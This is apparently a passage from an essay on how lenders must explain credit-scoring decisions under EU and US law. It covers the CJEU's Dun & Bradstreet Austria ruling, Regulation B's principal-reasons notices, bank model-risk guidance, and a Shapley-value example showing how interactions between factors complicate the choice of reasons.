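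The complaint about group statistics applies equally to both kinds of model, but a forest's complexity makes its forecast harder to contest. "Applicants with six recent credit applications default more often" describes a group, and the woman in the example can explain why she is unlike most of it. A forest compares her with a different set of people in every tree. Nobody can describe that combined group, so she can't explain how she differs from it. She can still contest the forecast by pointing out facts the model lacks.

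### The €10 phone contract

European law has addressed explanation more directly than justification. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows people subject to certain automated decisions to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

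Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, sceptics pointed out that the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, which isn't binding. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the binding rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret. The information it sent showed that she had very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to say what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed items including the data used,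 the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let her express her view and contest the decision, which is close to the interest Vredenburgh describes.

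Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The Court wrote that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so a lender with a forest couldn't comply by printing an applicant's path through each tree. It also couldn't refuse to explain because the forest is complex, since the Court held that complicated operations do not relieve anyone of the duty to explain. A lender with a logistic regression wouldn't automatically comply by providing the formula, which would mean little to most applicants. A short card showing the applicant's points on each line might be intelligible enough, but the Court didn't have to decide that.

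The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which data the agency used and how.

The ruling also addresses the suspicion that the agency's account was false, requiring the agency to explain any difference between its actual profile of CK and the one it described to her. When a company claims trade secrets, it must show the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access is therefore invalid. CK may never be able to verify the explanation herself, but an authority or court with the power to demand the model can check it for her.

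The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that a score itself counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A forecast that an officer gives little weight would fall outside that rule. In any case, the GDPR doesn't govern police work, which has its own directive.

### Giving reasons after the fact

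Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks a lender should justify its decision to the borrower, and that even a good technical explanation doesn't do this. The justification should consist of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. He compares the lender with a judge, whom people expect to show how the facts and the law lead to the result, but not to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. Philosophers of science call how someone reached a conclusion the context of discovery, and distinguish it from the context of justification, which concerns the support for that conclusion.

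Some evidence suggests that technical explanations fail outside the laboratory. Lawyers who saw the output of SHAP, LIME and a similar method were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the reasoning they worked with. European courts have also accepted very general disclosures. The Amsterdam court of appeal required a company to reveal only the aggregate weights of its factors, which describe all cases and may reveal little about any one case. A model might give income half the weight overall, while a particular refusal depended mainly on credit history.

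The analogy with judges has a gap, however. A judge's written reasons have to support her decision, and a higher court can overturn it if they don't. A lender that refuses someone because of a score can write a sensible letter that has no connection with the refusal. Górski partly answers this objection with another comparison. A judge who relies on an expert witness may not simply report that the expert has decided. By the same logic, a lender would need its own reasons for refusing, with the score as one piece of evidence. If it has none, the grounds in its letter played no part in the decision.

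EU credit law does limit which reasons may count against a borrower, whatever the form of the model. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. CK's case involved a phone contract, but the expert listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. A lender would find it hard to defend at least sex as a financial circumstance.

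The directive also entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Górski points out that this right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, a lower bar than the GDPR's. He concludes that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring, because that article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. So a lender will still have to explain its refusals even if its regression falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

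### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires them to state the "principal reasons" and to be specific. According to the text quoted on BankersOnline, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

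According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This closes the gap in Górski's analogy, because a lender can't offer a respectable reason in place of the real one. Nor can a lender use the sample forms in the regulation's appendix to get around the rule. In the version republished by CustomsMobile, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" instead of ticking "insufficient credit references" on the form.

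The notice can still give little detail. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, as CustomsMobile's copy also shows. The applicant then knows which factor to check, but may not know how it would need to change.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency then issuing guidance on these notices, confirmed in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. Its *Circular 2023-03* added that ticking reasons on the sample form satisfies the duty only if those reasons are specific and are the principal ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

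The duty remains after the withdrawal of the circulars, which had only interpreted it. Shanklin and colleagues note that the Act, the regulation's notice requirement and the official commentary are all still in place. A lender whose model has 1,000 trees must still find the principal reasons for each refusal, though no current CFPB document states this requirement for algorithms in particular.

A separate change that may matter more took effect on 21 July 2026, when a rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group more than others without good reason. An outcome audit that finds such a gap now carries less weight under the regulation, which still prohibits treating people differently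 because of a protected characteristic. Congress intended refusal notices to deter such differential treatment, expecting that lenders who must give reasons would hesitate to act on bad ones. The notices are less suited to exposing gaps between groups, because each applicant sees only their own.

### Bank guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other American bank regulators, replaced the general guidance on models from 2011, known as SR 11-7. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

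The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, but covers other AI models, so it covers a credit-scoring ensemble. It also appears to cover a fitted scorecard, since its definition of a model includes methods that apply statistical theory and excludes only simple arithmetic and rules not based on such theory. The regulators treat complexity as one of several sources of risk and don't divide models into readable and opaque.

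Regulators advise banks to check whether a model's design is sound and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. For some models, banks can check the design by examining the theory behind the model. For others, the regulators write, using interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. Regulators therefore encourage banks to compare an ensemble with a formula but do not require it.

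All this is meant to protect the bank from unreliable models. The guidance defines model risk as possible adverse *financial* consequences, so a model that wrongly refuses a small number of creditworthy people may cost a bank little and pass every check. The OCC, the national bank regulator, adopted the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI.

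### Which explanations satisfy these duties

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but its commentary gives two examples. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard.

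Even when a scorecard's formula is readable, the principal reason for a decision can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 20 for income. People who just pass average 25 and 40, so compared with them, the applicant's larger shortfall is in income. The averages for all applicants are 30 and 30, which makes payment history the larger shortfall. The commentary accepts either reason.

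Reasons are harder to choose for an ensemble's forecast because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in log-odds among the factors, and selects those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues test it on an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently.

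| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. The notice would also give her no reason to check the lender's record of her existing credit, even if that record was wrong.

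Suppose also that she was 3.5 above the lender's limit. Correcting only her credit history, or only her use of credit, would then have got her the loan, but correcting only one of the factors named in the notice would not. This can't happen with a points score, because each factor's share equals the fall in the score from improving that factor to the reference level. The conflict comes from the interaction, so a short formula with the same interaction would produce it too.

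Ranking factors by what each would change on its own can miss interactions between them. If a model adds a penalty when *either* of two things is wrong, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there are good legal grounds for choosing a reference close to the passing mark, but that the law doesn't settle how to treat interactions. In their own illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a much stronger reference, an applicant at the 75th percentile on every input.

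A lender can therefore defend a Shapley ranking under Regulation B, but the resulting notice may not help the applicant find an error. A single contrastive explanation can help the applicant but may omit a reason that the lender must disclose. For example, "With a longer credit history you would have been accepted" is true and useful, but it leaves out the missed payments, which have the largest Shapley share and may well be a principal reason for the denial. A list of every minimal change that would have led to acceptance would include the missed payments. In this case there are three such changes: a longer credit history, lower use of credit, or improvements in both missed payments and recent applications.

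The position is nearly reversed in the EU, where the Court of Justice suggested telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result, as a contrastive explanation does. Shapley values don't show this for an ensemble, since two models can produce the same values for a person but respond differently to the same change. Shapley values might still help to show which data mattered, alongside a plain account of the procedure. A contrastive explanation needs that account too, because the Court also asked for the principles the agency actually applied.

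A lender that operates on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore need two explanations of the same forecast. In either one, the lender could truthfully tell the woman with six credit applications that they counted against her. To defend the refusal, it would still have to argue that it is fair to count comparing offers against a borrower. It would have to make the same argument if it had used a points card that deducted points for the six applications.
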